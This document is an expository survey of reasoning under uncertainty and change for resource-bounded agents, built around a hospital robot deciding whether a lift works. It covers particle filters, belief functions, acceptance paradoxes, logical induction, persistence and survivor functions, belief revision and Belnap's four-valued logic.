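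Particle filters, which Neil Gordon, David Salmond and Adrian Smith introduced in 1993, apply sampling to a world that changes. The filter replaces the belief state with a fixed number of particles, each of which is a guess at the true state. For the lift, 1,000 particles might consist of 800 in which it works and 200 in which it is broken. When the robot sees the notice, the filter weights each working particle by 0.05 and each broken one by 0.9, for totals of 40 and 180. It then draws 1,000 new particles in proportion to these weights, and the lift works in about 182 of them.

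Each step takes a fixed amount of computation, which suits a resource-bounded agent, but the filter's sample of particles may not include the true state. If a state has a probability of 0.001, a random sample of 1,000 particles contains no example of it about 37 per cent of the time. The filter then assigns the state zero probability, and later evidence for it has no effect unless a particle moves there. Using more particles makes this less likely, but halving the typical error takes four times as many, and the number needed can grow very quickly with the number of facts.

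### What a single number hides

A robot that is new to a hospital and knows nothing about its lifts might assign a probability of 0.5 to "the east lift works". Another robot that has checked the lift on 1,000 mornings and found it working on 500 of them also assigns 0.5. The number doesn't show which robot has evidence. Bonissone recounts that supporters of interval methods disputed the assumption that a single number is enough to represent uncertainty, which is one of the axioms from which the physicist Richard Cox had derived the rules of probability.

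The statistician Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, who developed Dempster's ideas into a general theory in 1976, proposed belief functions as an alternative. The agent assigns masses, numbers that add up to 1, to non-empty sets of possibilities. Mass on a set supports the claim that one of its possibilities is true, without indicating which one. The belief in a statement, Bel, measures the support for it and is the total mass on sets in which every possibility makes the statement true. Its plausibility, Pl, measures how much of the evidence is compatible with it and is the total mass on sets in which at least one possibility makes it true.

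| Evidence about the lift | Mass on "works" | Mass on "broken" | Mass on "either" | Bel(works) | Pl(works) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It worked on half of 1,000 mornings | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A porter whose word is good 8 times in 10 reports that it works | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

In the porter's case, the remaining 0.2 does not count as evidence that the lift is broken, because if the porter's report is unreliable this time, the robot has learned nothing about the lift.

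To combine independent sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their masses and gives each product to the possibilities that both sets share. It discards the products of sets that share none, then scales up the rest so that they add to 1. Suppose the robot also sees a notice saying that the lift is broken, and considers it reliable 7 times in 10. The product for "works" is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, for "broken" 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and for "either" 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The rule discards the remaining 0.56 because the porter and the notice cannot both be right. After scaling, the belief that the lift works is 0.55 and the belief that it is broken is 0.32.

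Dempster's rule can give strange results because it discards conflict, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose one engineer assigns 0.99 to a motor fault and 0.01 to a door fault, and another assigns 0.99 to a cable fault and 0.01 to a door fault. The rule gives the door fault a belief of 1 because it is the only explanation both engineers allow, although both thought it very unlikely. Bayesian updating gives the same answer if each engineer's figures are used as likelihoods. The mistake is that each engineer assigned zero to the other's favourite explanation, which rules it out completely.

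The amount of computation required is a more serious objection for a resource-bounded agent. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible states, which form about 1.8 × 10^308 sets, any of which could carry mass. Bonissone's own system, RUM, avoids this by keeping only a lower and an upper bound for each statement. It calculates the strength of "A and B" from the strengths of A and B alone, using one of five formulas. For strengths of 0.7 and 0.6, three of these formulas give 0.3, 0.42 and 0.6. In probability theory, the right answer could be any number from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on how A and B are correlated, and RUM doesn't store that information. This simplification lets RUM pass its bounds through all its rules in time proportional to their number, as long as the rules form no loops and none has an "or" in its conclusion. If a lower bound rises above the upper one, a separate program looks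 for the source of the conflict, which can take exponential time.

Bayesians reply that probability can already represent the difference between the two robots, in how each would respond to new evidence. Suppose both started out treating every long-run success rate for the lift as equally likely. After k good mornings out of n, the probability that the lift will work next time is (k + 1)/(n + 2), a formula due to Pierre-Simon Laplace. This gives 1/2 for the new robot and 501/1,002, also 1/2, for the experienced one. If the lift then fails once, the new robot's probability falls to 1/3 and the other's to 0.4995. For a decision that neither robot can postpone, Bayesians add, only the 0.5 matters. (Pei Wang's NARS separates the two quantities explicitly, with one number for frequency and another for confidence.)

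The reply is convincing for the experienced robot but less so for the new one, whose probability of 1/2 depends on how it divides the possibilities. If it lists "works", "motor fault" and "door fault" and treats them equally, "works" gets a probability of 1/3. A belief function with all its mass on "either" doesn't change when the robot splits "broken" into two kinds of fault. But a robot with Bel 0 and Pl 1 still needs another rule to decide whether to go to the lift.

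### From degrees to plain beliefs

Two well-known paradoxes show that the robot's beliefs become inconsistent if it accepts every statement whose probability is at least, say, 0.99 and applies ordinary logic to them. Converting probabilities into plain beliefs this way would, however, be simpler than reasoning with the probabilities.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the lottery paradox in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so the agent accepts, for each ticket, that it will lose. It also accepts that one of them will win. These 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true. Any acceptance threshold below 1 leads to the same contradiction in a large enough lottery. A threshold of 0.9999, for example, fails in any lottery with more than 10,000 tickets.

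David Makinson's 1965 preface paradox raises the same problem as the lottery paradox, using a book instead of a lottery. An author has checked each of the book's 300 statements and gives each a probability of 0.99. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole book is correct is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. With an acceptance threshold of 0.95, the author should accept every statement and also accept that at least one is false, which has a probability of about 0.951. Authors often admit this in their prefaces, which seems reasonable. A robot with 300 fairly reliable beliefs is in the same position.

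Kyburg's solution was to reject the principle that an agent which accepts A and accepts B must also accept "A and B". The agent can still combine a few beliefs safely. The philosopher Ernest Adams proved that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is never greater than the sum of its premises' uncertainties, where uncertainty is 1 minus probability. A conclusion from ten premises that each have probability 0.99 therefore has a probability of at least 0.9, but with 300 such premises there is no guarantee. Kyburg's approach suits a resource-bounded agent, which rarely combines 300 beliefs, but the agent must count the uncertain premises each conclusion depends on.

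Pollock would have the agent accept nothing about individual tickets. For each ticket, the belief that the other 999 will lose supports the conclusion that this one will win, so every argument that a ticket will lose has a rebutting defeater. However, this can remove useful beliefs. If exactly one of a hospital group's 1,000 lifts is broken today, a robot with no other information could not believe that any particular lift works. Lemos discusses a stricter rule, under which the agent accepts only beliefs with a probability infinitesimally close to 1. Any finite number of such beliefs can be combined safely, but hardly anything a robot sees would qualify, and Lemos expects an agent under time pressure to relax the rule.

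Some Bayesians, notably Richard Jeffrey, decline to convert probabilities into plain beliefs. That removes both paradoxes, but the agent must then do all the computation that probabilistic inference requires.

Wolfgang Spohn, a German philosopher, proposed a system in 1988 that has both degrees and plain beliefs. A ranking function gives each possible world a whole number, its rank, which measures how surprising it would be. At least one world has rank 0, meaning no surprise. The rank of a statement is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true, and the agent believes a statement if its negation has a rank above 0. For the lift, the ranks might be:

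| | Notice | No notice |
|---|---|---|
| Lift works | 2 | 0 |
| Lift broken | 1 | 2 |

"The lift is broken" has rank 1, so the robot believes the lift works. When it sees the notice, it drops the right-hand column and subtracts 1 from each rank in the other, so that the lowest rank is 0 again. "Works" now has rank 1 and "broken" has rank 0, so the robot believes the lift is broken. These ranks are roughly the orders of magnitude of the earlier probabilities, where each step is a factor of about five.

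Beliefs based on ranks never contradict each other. If "not A" and "not B" both have ranks above 0, so does "not A or not B", because its rank is the lower of the two. In the lottery some ticket must win, so there is at least one ticket whose winning has rank 0. The tickets are all alike, so the same is true of every ticket, and the agent has no belief about whether any particular ticket will win. Ranks handle the preface less well, because an author who believes each of the 300 statements must also believe that the whole book is correct, however long it is. Ranks can't represent many small doubts adding up to a large one, which an agent with a large memory needs to keep track of.

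### Uncertainty about what follows

All these methods assume a logically omniscient agent, one that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. But the robot with twenty deliveries to plan may be unsure whether any order of visits takes less than forty minutes, because there are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, too many to check.

Probability theory doesn't allow doubt about a mathematical truth, even one that an agent hasn't had time to check. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) illustrate this in *Logical Induction* with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. A statement can't be less probable than one that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2.

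The usual defence of the probability rules is the Dutch book argument. If an agent's probabilities break the rules, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that it considers fair but that must lose it money overall. Suppose an agent that hasn't calculated the digit sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. If it is a 7, the agent is certain to lose 90 cents. But the bookmaker has to know the digit to exploit the agent deliberately.

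In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that a set of bets shows an agent to be irrational only if the agent would lose in every world it has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. Until the agent has calculated the digit, it may treat all ten digits as possible and give each a probability of 0.1. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed a similar weakening of the rules in 1950.

Good also proved, in 1967, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and the same reasoning shows when a calculation is worth doing. Suppose the robot can either take an extra parcel, which is worth 10 if the parcel fits into the schedule and 0 if it doesn't, or leave it to a porter, which is worth 7. If the probability that the parcel fits is 0.6, taking it has an expected value of 6, so the robot should leave it. If the robot first worked out whether the parcel fits, it could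 take the parcel only when it fits, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8. This is 1.8 more than leaving the parcel to the porter, so the calculation is worth doing if the resources it uses are worth less than 1.8.

These proposals allow doubt about mathematical facts, but they don't settle what probabilities an agent should assign before it has a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues propose a test that treats the agent's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 0.3. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, the agent publishes new prices, and traders buy and sell at them. A trader is any betting strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit.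 The agent is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit the market.

A trader can profit from a pricing mistake without understanding the statement being priced. If a statement costs 30 cents and its negation 50 cents, the trader can buy both for 80 cents, and one of them will pay $1. Traders could exploit a market that kept making such mistakes, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making them.

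Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this test, and that any agent that meets it has many other desirable properties. The price of each statement converges, because a trader could profit from endless swings by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the ordinary rules of probability. If no efficient method can predict the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

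The agent can also come to trust theorems before they are proved. If a program can quickly generate an endless sequence of theorems, the agent's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if the theorem prover takes far longer to prove it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to begin trusting new ones before finding their proofs.

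The algorithm that achieves this combines an ever-growing list of traders into one large trader, gives each a budget, and searches for prices at which the large trader can make almost no profit. Such prices always exist because the rules require each trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. But the search is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's runtime "abysmal" and present it as a theoretical ideal. The algorithm also doesn't choose which questions are worth thinking about, which a robot with a deadline has to do.

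A faster program would not remove every difficulty. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate in advance how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of any given theorem. If one could, an agent could wait that long and conclude from a low price that the statement was not a theorem. The agent could then decide what is provable in arithmetic, which is impossible. The test also permits any prices on any finite number of days, so a market could pass even if its prices were meaningless for the first million days. Passing therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot's estimate for its twenty deliveries is any good this morning. The robot can still apply one of the theory's principles, which is to judge an unsolved problem by similar ones. If 70 of its last 100 lists of about this length fitted into forty minutes, 0.7 is a sensible starting estimate.

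## How long should a belief be trusted after the observation that produced it?

A hospital robot sees the east lift working at 9:00 and stores the belief "the east lift works". If the motor fails at 9:40, the belief becomes false but stays in the robot's memory. A stale belief is one that was correct when the agent formed it but that the agent still uses after the world has changed. Language-model agents that keep notes from earlier tasks have the same problem.

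To plan a delivery, the robot needs to know whether the lift works now, which it has to infer from what it saw at 9:00. One way to limit this inference is to give the belief a validity interval, the period during which the agent takes it to hold. The AERA architecture gives one to every fact. Sometimes the information includes the end of the interval, as when a sign reads "closed until noon", but usually the agent has to estimate it. Once the interval is over, the robot should treat the state of the lift as unknown rather than assume that the lift is broken. The interval is also defeasible, so if the robot sees an out-of-order notice before the interval ends, it has a reason to stop relying on the belief.

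### Valid time and recording time

A belief can have two dates. Database researchers call the time at which a fact holds its valid time, and the time at which the system stored it its transaction time, or recording time. Suppose the lift breaks down at 9:40, the robot plans a delivery at 9:50, and the maintenance log reports the breakdown to the robot at 10:20. The robot's memory should then contain:

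| Statement | Valid time | Recording time |
|---|---|---|
| The east lift works | from 9:00 | 9:00 |
| The east lift is out of order | from 9:40 | 10:20 |

The valid times show that the lift was not working at 9:50, but the recording times show that the robot still had good reason to think it was, so the plan was sensible at the time. The robot needs the valid times to avoid dating the breakdown to 10:20, and it needs the recording times to identify the other plans it made between 9:40 and 10:20, when it was relying on a stale belief.

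### Persistence and the frame problem

The robot cannot watch the lift all day, so it has to assume persistence, meaning that an observed fact stays true until something changes it. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that they needed this assumption in 1969, when they tried to describe actions in logic, and they called the difficulty the frame problem. Kautz, in *The Logic of Persistence*, defines it as the problem of representing a changing world so that one can formally infer which facts an action leaves unchanged. In classical logic, the robot can't infer that opening a door leaves a parcel where it was unless somebody states it. With 50 actions and 1,000 facts, the robot might need up to 50,000 such statements.

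A default seems to replace them all: if a fact is true now, and it is consistent to suppose that it will be true at the next moment, conclude that it will be. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this idea on a very short story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. A man is alive and a gun is loaded. Somebody waits for a moment and then fires the gun at him. Firing a loaded gun at him kills him. Two sets of beliefs fit these facts and the persistence default:

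- The gun stays loaded during the wait, so the man dies. "Alive" stops persisting at the shot.
- The man stays alive through the shot. The gun therefore cannot have been loaded when it went off, so "loaded" must have stopped persisting during the wait.

Each story contains one exception to persistence, so counting exceptions doesn't help in choosing between them. A cautious agent therefore does not conclude that the man dies, although any human reader would. Kautz reports that Hanks and McDermott found all the default logics of the time inadequate for reasoning about persistence.

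Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the story in which changes happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer here, because the gun becoming unloaded would be an earlier change than the man's death. The rule works badly elsewhere, as *Possibilistic decreasing persistence* (Driankov and Lang, 2013), a paper from the early 1990s, explains. If it is raining at 10 a.m. and dry at 6 p.m., the rule implies that the rain lasted until just before six.

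### Projection that weakens with time

Pollock solves the shooting problem with the undercutting defeaters of his program OSCAR. Temporal projection, his version of the persistence default, makes "P was true at an earlier time" a defeasible reason for "P is true now". Information that an event sufficient to end P has occurred undercuts this inference. The shot therefore undercuts the inference that the man is still alive, but nothing undercuts the inference that the gun is still loaded, because the causal rule allows inferences only from cause to effect.

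In classical logic, a rule that says "if the cause is present, so is the effect" also implies that if the effect is absent, so is the cause. Zhang gives an example where this causes trouble. Suppose a light is on whenever its switch is on, and off whenever there is no power. If a robot cuts the power, the two rules together imply that the switch has moved.

Knowledge of causes doesn't help if the lift breaks down while nobody is watching. For such cases, Pollock's *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World* makes projection weaken with time. An object looks red at time 1 and blue at time 30, and OSCAR must determine its colour at time 50. If both projections were equally strong, they would defeat each other and OSCAR would have no answer. The program gives a reason a strength of 2ρⁿ − 1 after n time steps, where ρ is the probability that the fact survives one step. With ρ = 0.999, "red"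 has a strength of 0.904 after 49 steps and "blue" has 0.960 after 20, so OSCAR believes the object is blue. OSCAR stops projecting after about 693 steps, when the probability of survival has fallen to one half and the strength reaches zero.

Not every statement should persist. If the lift works at 9:00, then "the lift works or the pharmacy is on fire" is also true at 9:00. When the robot finds the lift broken at 10:00, it stops projecting "the lift works". If it still projected the "or" statement, it would conclude that the pharmacy is on fire. Pollock prevents this by letting only certain statements persist, mainly simple facts, alone or joined by "and". He admits that he has no general theory of which statements qualify.

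### Survivor functions

OSCAR starts with the same value of ρ for everything, but a lift and a parked trolley stay in the same state for different lengths of time. *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection* (Dean and Kanazawa, 1989) gives each kind of fact its own survivor function, the probability that a fact of that kind is still true a given time after it was true. The paper shows why this is necessary with the example of a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train. The commuter can easily predict that the newspaper won't be there on the next trip, but not what will remove it or when. Under the plain persistence default, the commuter would have to predict an event that removes the newspaper before giving up the belief that it is still there.

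The simplest survivor function is exponential:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate at which facts of this kind stop being true. If the east lift breaks down at a rate of 0.1 per hour and nobody repairs it, the probability that it still works after two hours is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82.

If the robot relies on a belief only while its probability is at least θ, the same formula gives an expiry time of −ln θ / λ hours. For θ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1 per hour, this is about 63 minutes, so the robot can rely on what it saw at 9:00 until about 10:03.

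An exponential curve assumes that the risk of a breakdown in the next minute is the same however long the lift has been running. The robot therefore only has to multiply its probability by about 0.998 every minute, and doesn't need to remember when it last saw the lift.

Dean and Kanazawa also cover facts that began at an uncertain time. If f(z) is the probability density for the fact having become true at time z, the probability that it is true at time t is

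π(t) = ∫ f(z) e^(−λ(t − z)) dz

where the integral runs over all times up to t. Suppose an engineer reports repairing the lift at some point between 8:00 and 9:00, and every moment in that hour is equally likely. The probability that the lift works at 10:00 is then about 0.86. It would be 0.82 if the repair had certainly finished at 8:00 and 0.90 if it had finished at 9:00.

### When to look again

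The threshold of 0.9 was arbitrary. A better one depends on what a mistake costs and what it costs to check. Let L be the extra cost of going to the lift and finding it broken, and c the cost of checking beforehand, for example by asking a porter. If the lift works with probability p, going without a check costs (1 − p)L on average. The robot should therefore check when (1 − p)L is greater than c, which means when p is below 1 − c/L. With a breakdown rate of 0.1 per hour, this gives:

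| Delivery | Cost of checking | Cost of a mistake | Threshold | Belief expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine parcel | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 63 minutes |
| Urgent blood | 1 | 50 | 0.98 | 12 minutes |
| Laundry, with no porter nearby | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 6.9 hours |

An observation becomes too old to rely on for delivering blood long before it becomes too old for delivering laundry. The robot should therefore store the time of the observation and the rate, and calculate a separate expiry time for each use instead of a single one for all deliveries. The calculation assumes that the check is reliable and that nothing changes between the check and the trip.

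Dean and Kanazawa's planner records why it chose a plan and how far the plan's expected value may fall before it has to reevaluate the choice. They use a cruder rule for individual facts. The program stops tracking a fact when its probability falls below a fixed threshold.

### Where the rates come from

An agent can estimate how quickly facts of each kind stop being true by recording how long they last. Dean and Kanazawa tested this with a simulated robot that loaded trucks, some of which drove away if they had to wait too long. Over 300 simulated days, the robot loaded 68.1 per cent of the trucks when it took them in order of arrival. It loaded 79.2 per cent when it learned survivor functions from the trucks it saw leave, and 79.6 per cent when it had the correct functions from the start. The test was favourable because the program was given the general shape of the functions and information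 about which trucks belonged to the same class.

Their way of estimating the rate is also questionable because it treats the average duration as the half-life, the time by which half of the facts have ceased to hold. On an exponential curve, the half-life is only about 69 per cent of the average. If a lift runs for ten hours on average before failing, its failure rate is 0.1 per hour, but this method gives 0.069, so the robot would trust its observation for 91 minutes instead of 63. The usual estimate, one divided by the average, avoids this error, but after ten breakdowns it is still typically off by about 30 per cent.

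If the assumed rate is too low, the robot trusts old observations for too long. Suppose the true rate is 0.22 per hour and the robot assumes 0.1. When its belief expires after 63 minutes, the probability that the lift works is only 0.79, so the robot is wrong about twice as often as it expects. If the assumed rate is too high, the robot wastes time on checks.

The shape of the curve can also be wrong. A battery that reliably lasts about eight hours is almost certain to be working after two, but an exponential curve with the same average gives a probability of only 0.78. Dean and Kanazawa found that this kind of error can reverse a decision. Drivers usually wait for a while and then start to leave, whereas an exponential curve falls fastest at the beginning. With that curve, the planner would tend to load the truck that had arrived last, because it seemed most likely to still be there. Dean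 and Kanazawa added an initial period without decay and also proposed survivor functions that fall in a straight line.

Pollock argues that no agent can learn all its rates from nothing. To find out whether the lift still works, the robot has to recognise it as the same lift by features such as position and colour. If those features changed at random, the robot could never compare the lift's current state with an earlier one. The agent therefore needs a built-in presumption that most things it can perceive are stable, and it can refine this presumption through experience.

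### Unknown is not the same as false

With a breakdown rate of 0.1 per hour, the probability that the lift still works 24 hours after it was seen working is only 0.09. This is far too low for a hospital with engineers, since somebody has probably repaired it if it broke down. Driankov and Lang make the same objection using rain. A week after a shower, a survivor function makes it almost certain that the weather is dry, but the agent doesn't know whether it is raining.

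Adding repairs removes the worst of the error. If the lift breaks down at a rate of λ = 0.1 per hour and engineers repair it at a rate of μ = 0.4, the probability that it works t hours after the robot saw it working is

p(t) = μ/(λ + μ) + λ/(λ + μ) × e^(−(λ + μ)t) = 0.8 + 0.2e^(−0.5t)

This gives 0.87 after two hours. After a day it has settled at 0.8, the long-run share of the time that the lift works.

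Driankov and Lang find this kind of correction insufficient because a probability that levels off still doesn't express growing ignorance. They use possibility theory, in which a statement and its negation each have a degree of certainty and both degrees can be zero. The certainty that a parking space is still free might fall steadily from one to zero over an hour during the day, or over four hours at night. After that, the agent is certain of neither "free" nor "taken".

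For the lift, the probability seems more useful. If the robot has good records, the figure of 0.8 is informative, and the robot needs a number of this kind to calculate when to check. In a new hospital without records, two zeros are a more accurate description of what the robot knows, but it cannot use them to decide whether to go to the lift. Somebody also has to supply the curves for possibility theory.

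### Revision and update

When a robot that believes a lift is working sees an out-of-order notice, its belief may have been wrong from the start, or the lift may have broken since. In 1991 Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon showed that these cases call for different operations, called revision and update. An agent revises its beliefs when new information shows that an earlier one was wrong, and updates them when the world has changed since it formed them.

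Suppose the robot believes that exactly one of the hospital's two lifts works, but doesn't know which. It then receives the message "the east lift works". The message might come from a porter who has just tried the east lift, and nothing has changed. Or it might come from an engineer whose job was to get the east lift working, whatever state it was in.

| What the robot thought possible | After the porter's message (revision) | After the engineer's message (update) |
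|---|---|---|
| East works, west broken | still possible | east works, west broken |
| East broken, west works | impossible | east works, west works |

Revision removes the possibilities that conflict with the message, so the robot concludes that the west lift is broken. Update changes each possibility just enough to make the message true. The robot then doesn't know whether the west lift works, because repairing one lift does not break the other. If it used revision for the engineer's message, it would avoid a lift that may be working.

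The belief-state formula for partial observation does both jobs: its transition probabilities perform the update and its observation probabilities the revision.

Dating beliefs makes it easier to update them when the world changes. If the lift broke down at 9:40, a robot can keep the belief "the lift worked at 9:00" and only has to stop assuming the lift still works. Revision is needed when the 9:00 belief was wrong to begin with. The robot then has to remove it, and should also doubt whatever else the camera that produced it reported that morning.

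### Change that nobody predicted

The robot often has to work out for itself what has changed. *Reasoning about unpredicted change and explicit time* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang, 2024), which dates from the mid-1990s, calls a change with no known reason a surprise. Its method first assumes that every fact stays the same from one observation of it to the next. If these assumptions contradict the observations, the method looks for the smallest sets of assumptions to drop. Each dropped assumption is a surprise, which must have happened between the two observations that the assumption spans. Programs that look for faulty components in machines solve the same problem, so an agent can use their algorithms.

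In their example, a cat named Albert is asleep indoors at 6:00, and another named Bart is asleep indoors at 6:15. At 6:20 there is a cat in the garden, too far away to identify. Albert may have gone out in the last 20 minutes, or Bart in the last five. Both could have gone out, but that explanation assumes one more unexpected event than is needed.

To rank the two explanations, let a and b be the small probabilities that Albert and Bart go out in any given minute. The probability that Albert went out is about 20a / (20a + 5b). If a = b, this is 4/5, because the information about Albert is four times as old. If b = 4a, the two explanations are equally likely.

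These approximations work only if changes are rare over the whole period. For the lift, which breaks down at a rate of 0.1 per hour, they are reasonable over an hour but not over a day, because the lift may break down twice in a day if engineers keep repairing it.

Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang also assume that every observation is correct, so their method can never conclude that Albert was outside all along. It covers only one of the robot's three explanations for the notice. Probabilities can cover all three. Suppose the robot returns at 10:00, the lift breaks down at a rate of 0.1 per hour and is not repaired, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it was already broken when the robot saw it at 9:00. The chances of a notice are the same as in the earlier calculation.

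| Explanation | Probability before seeing the notice | Chance of a notice | Probability after seeing it | What happens to the 9:00 belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lift broke down after 9:00 | 0.094 | 0.9 | 0.61 | keep it, but stop projecting it |
| The robot misjudged the lift | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.06 | withdraw it |
| The lift works and the notice is old | 0.896 | 0.05 | 0.32 | keep it and go on projecting it |

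The robot should probably treat the notice as a sign that something has changed and keep trusting the camera. The lift still has about a one in three chance of working, which may justify pressing the button if the robot is already in front of it.

### A logic of beliefs with intervals

A resource-bounded agent also needs to edit its stored intervals when it perceives something new. *Memory Management in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Pitoni, 2019) describes T-DLEK, a logic for doing this. T-DLEK keeps current beliefs in a working memory and general rules in a separate long-term memory. Every simple belief includes the interval over which it holds, so open(1, 3, door) means the door is open from time 1 to time 3.

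The agent changes its working memory through four mental operations: adding a perception, joining two beliefs with "and", applying a rule from long-term memory to a belief, and restructuring a belief that a newer one contradicts. A conclusion enters working memory only when the agent performs the operation that produces it, so the agent is not logically omniscient about its beliefs. The logic still assumes that the agent is logically omniscient about its long-term rules.

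Pitoni illustrates restructuring with a marriage. The agent's long-term memory contains the rules that a person who marries at time T is married from T + 1 onwards, that a person who divorces at T is divorced from T + 1 onwards, and that nobody is married and divorced at the same time. The agent learns that someone got married at time 5 and stores married(6, ∞). It then learns that the person got divorced at time 8 and stores divorced(9, ∞). The two beliefs conflict from time 9, so the agent replaces the first with married(6, 8). This keeps the information that the person was once married, which deleting the belief would have lost.

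In general, if the new interval lies inside the old one, the agent cuts the new interval out of the old one and keeps what is left on either side. This can mislead the robot about the lift. Counting in minutes from midnight, the robot stores works(540, ∞) at 9:00. If at 10:00 it stores only that the lift is out of order at minute 600, restructuring leaves works(540, 599) and works(601, ∞), so the robot expects the lift to be running again a minute later. The marriage example avoids this because the divorce's interval has no end. The robot needs a similar rule that treats a lift with a current out-of-order notice as out of order from that moment onwards.

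Pitoni shows that the logic's axioms are complete for finite intervals, meaning that they suffice to prove everything that holds in all its models. The theorem doesn't cover beliefs whose intervals have no end, such as married(6, ∞). Giving beliefs an end also matters in practice, because T-DLEK has no degrees of belief and no decay. If the robot stores works(540, ∞) and never passes the lift again, it will still believe next year that the lift works.

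## How can an agent go on reasoning when its beliefs contradict one another?

Suppose the robot at the lift holds three beliefs: the lift works, there is an out-of-order notice on it, and if there is a notice, the lift does not work. They can't all be true, but none of them is the negation of another. The robot finds the conflict only when it combines the notice with the rule and derives "the lift does not work". A robot with thousands of beliefs may have many such conflicts among beliefs it has never combined, and a full consistency check takes too much computation. If it reasons classically in the meantime, it risks deriving arbitrary conclusions, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, a property called explosion. It therefore needs a way of reasoning that gives sensible answers while some contradictions remain in its memory.

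### How much consistency can anyone demand?

*Memory, Reason, and Time* (Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis, 1991) describes a program that shows how contradictions can stay hidden. Its long-term memory holds a large stock of beliefs, but it reasons only with the few in its short-term memory. In one example, short-term memory has room for four beliefs. The program holds the belief that Tweety is a bird, retrieves the rule that birds fly, and concludes that Tweety flies. It then receives the information that Tweety is an ostrich, retrieves the rule that ostriches don't fly, and concludes that Tweety doesn't fly. The program can detect the conflict only once both conclusions are in short-term memory, even though both rules were in long-term memory from the start. When Elgot-Drapkin and her co-authors varied the size of short-term memory, the program needed room for at least eight beliefs to work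 effectively on its tasks, and more room brought no benefit.

Human memory is divided in a similar way, and the philosopher Christopher Cherniak thought theories of rationality should take account of this. Cherniak (1983) complained that philosophers, including W. V. Quine, almost always idealized the memory of the agents they described. In his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*, he argued that people usually notice a contradiction only between beliefs they recall at the same time. Dividing memory into compartments makes people less likely to notice contradictions, but a memory as large as ours would take too long to search without them. An inconsistency that looks foolish on its own may therefore be partly a side effect of a well-organized memory.

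Cherniak concluded that a finite mind can be required to be only partially consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his minimal consistency condition is that an agent would sometimes eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arise among its beliefs. He argued that trying to eliminate them all would be irrational, because people often have better things to do.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah objected that this condition excuses too much. An agent that removed a few inconsistencies, but only on Tuesdays, would satisfy it. Cherniak's theory of feasible inferences sets a stricter standard when the relevant information is easy for the agent to reach. If the robot is planning a trip in the east lift and has both "the lift works" and "the lift does not work" in its working memory, it has no excuse for ignoring the conflict, but it would have one if either belief were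 in a maintenance log it hadn't opened. This answers Appiah's objection for people, who can't choose how their memories work. It is less convincing for robots, because a designer could excuse almost any inconsistency by giving the robot a tiny working memory.

Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson raised a different difficulty. If someone believes p, that p implies q, and that q is false, no possible world fits those beliefs, so it is unclear what view of the world the person has. Cherniak replied that we can understand people who fall short of ideal rationality as long as they are minimally rational. This seems to describe correctly how we treat one another, but it doesn't specify what such a person should infer. The agent needs a logic that is not explosive, called a paraconsistent logic, to determine that.

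### Belnap's four values

In 1977 the American logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for a computer that answers questions using information from several sources. Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008), in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, describe its set of truth values as perhaps the best known of those that extend "true" and "false". Each value records what the sources have told the computer about a statement:

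- **True:** they have told it only that the statement is true.
- **False:** they have told it only that the statement is false.
- **Both:** they have told it that the statement is true and that it is false.
- **Neither:** they have told it nothing about the statement.

If a porter tells the robot that the east lift works and an engineer tells it that the lift doesn't work, "the east lift works" has the value "both". "Not" exchanges true and false and leaves the other two values as they are:

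| A | not A |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| false | true |
| both | both |
| neither | neither |

The table for "and" has one row for each value of A and one column for each value of B:

| A and B | B true | B false | B both | B neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | false | both | neither |
| **A false** | false | false | false | false |
| **A both** | both | false | both | false |
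| **A neither** | neither | false | false | neither |

Every entry comes from two rules. The robot counts "A and B" as told true if it has been told that both halves are true, and as told false if it has been told that at least one half is false. These rules explain the surprising result that "both" and "neither" combine to give "false". Suppose A is "the lift works", which the robot has been told is true and also told is false, and B is "the corridor is clear", about which it has been told nothing. "A and B" counts as told false because the robot has been told that A is false, but it doesn't count as told true because the robot hasn't been told that B is true.

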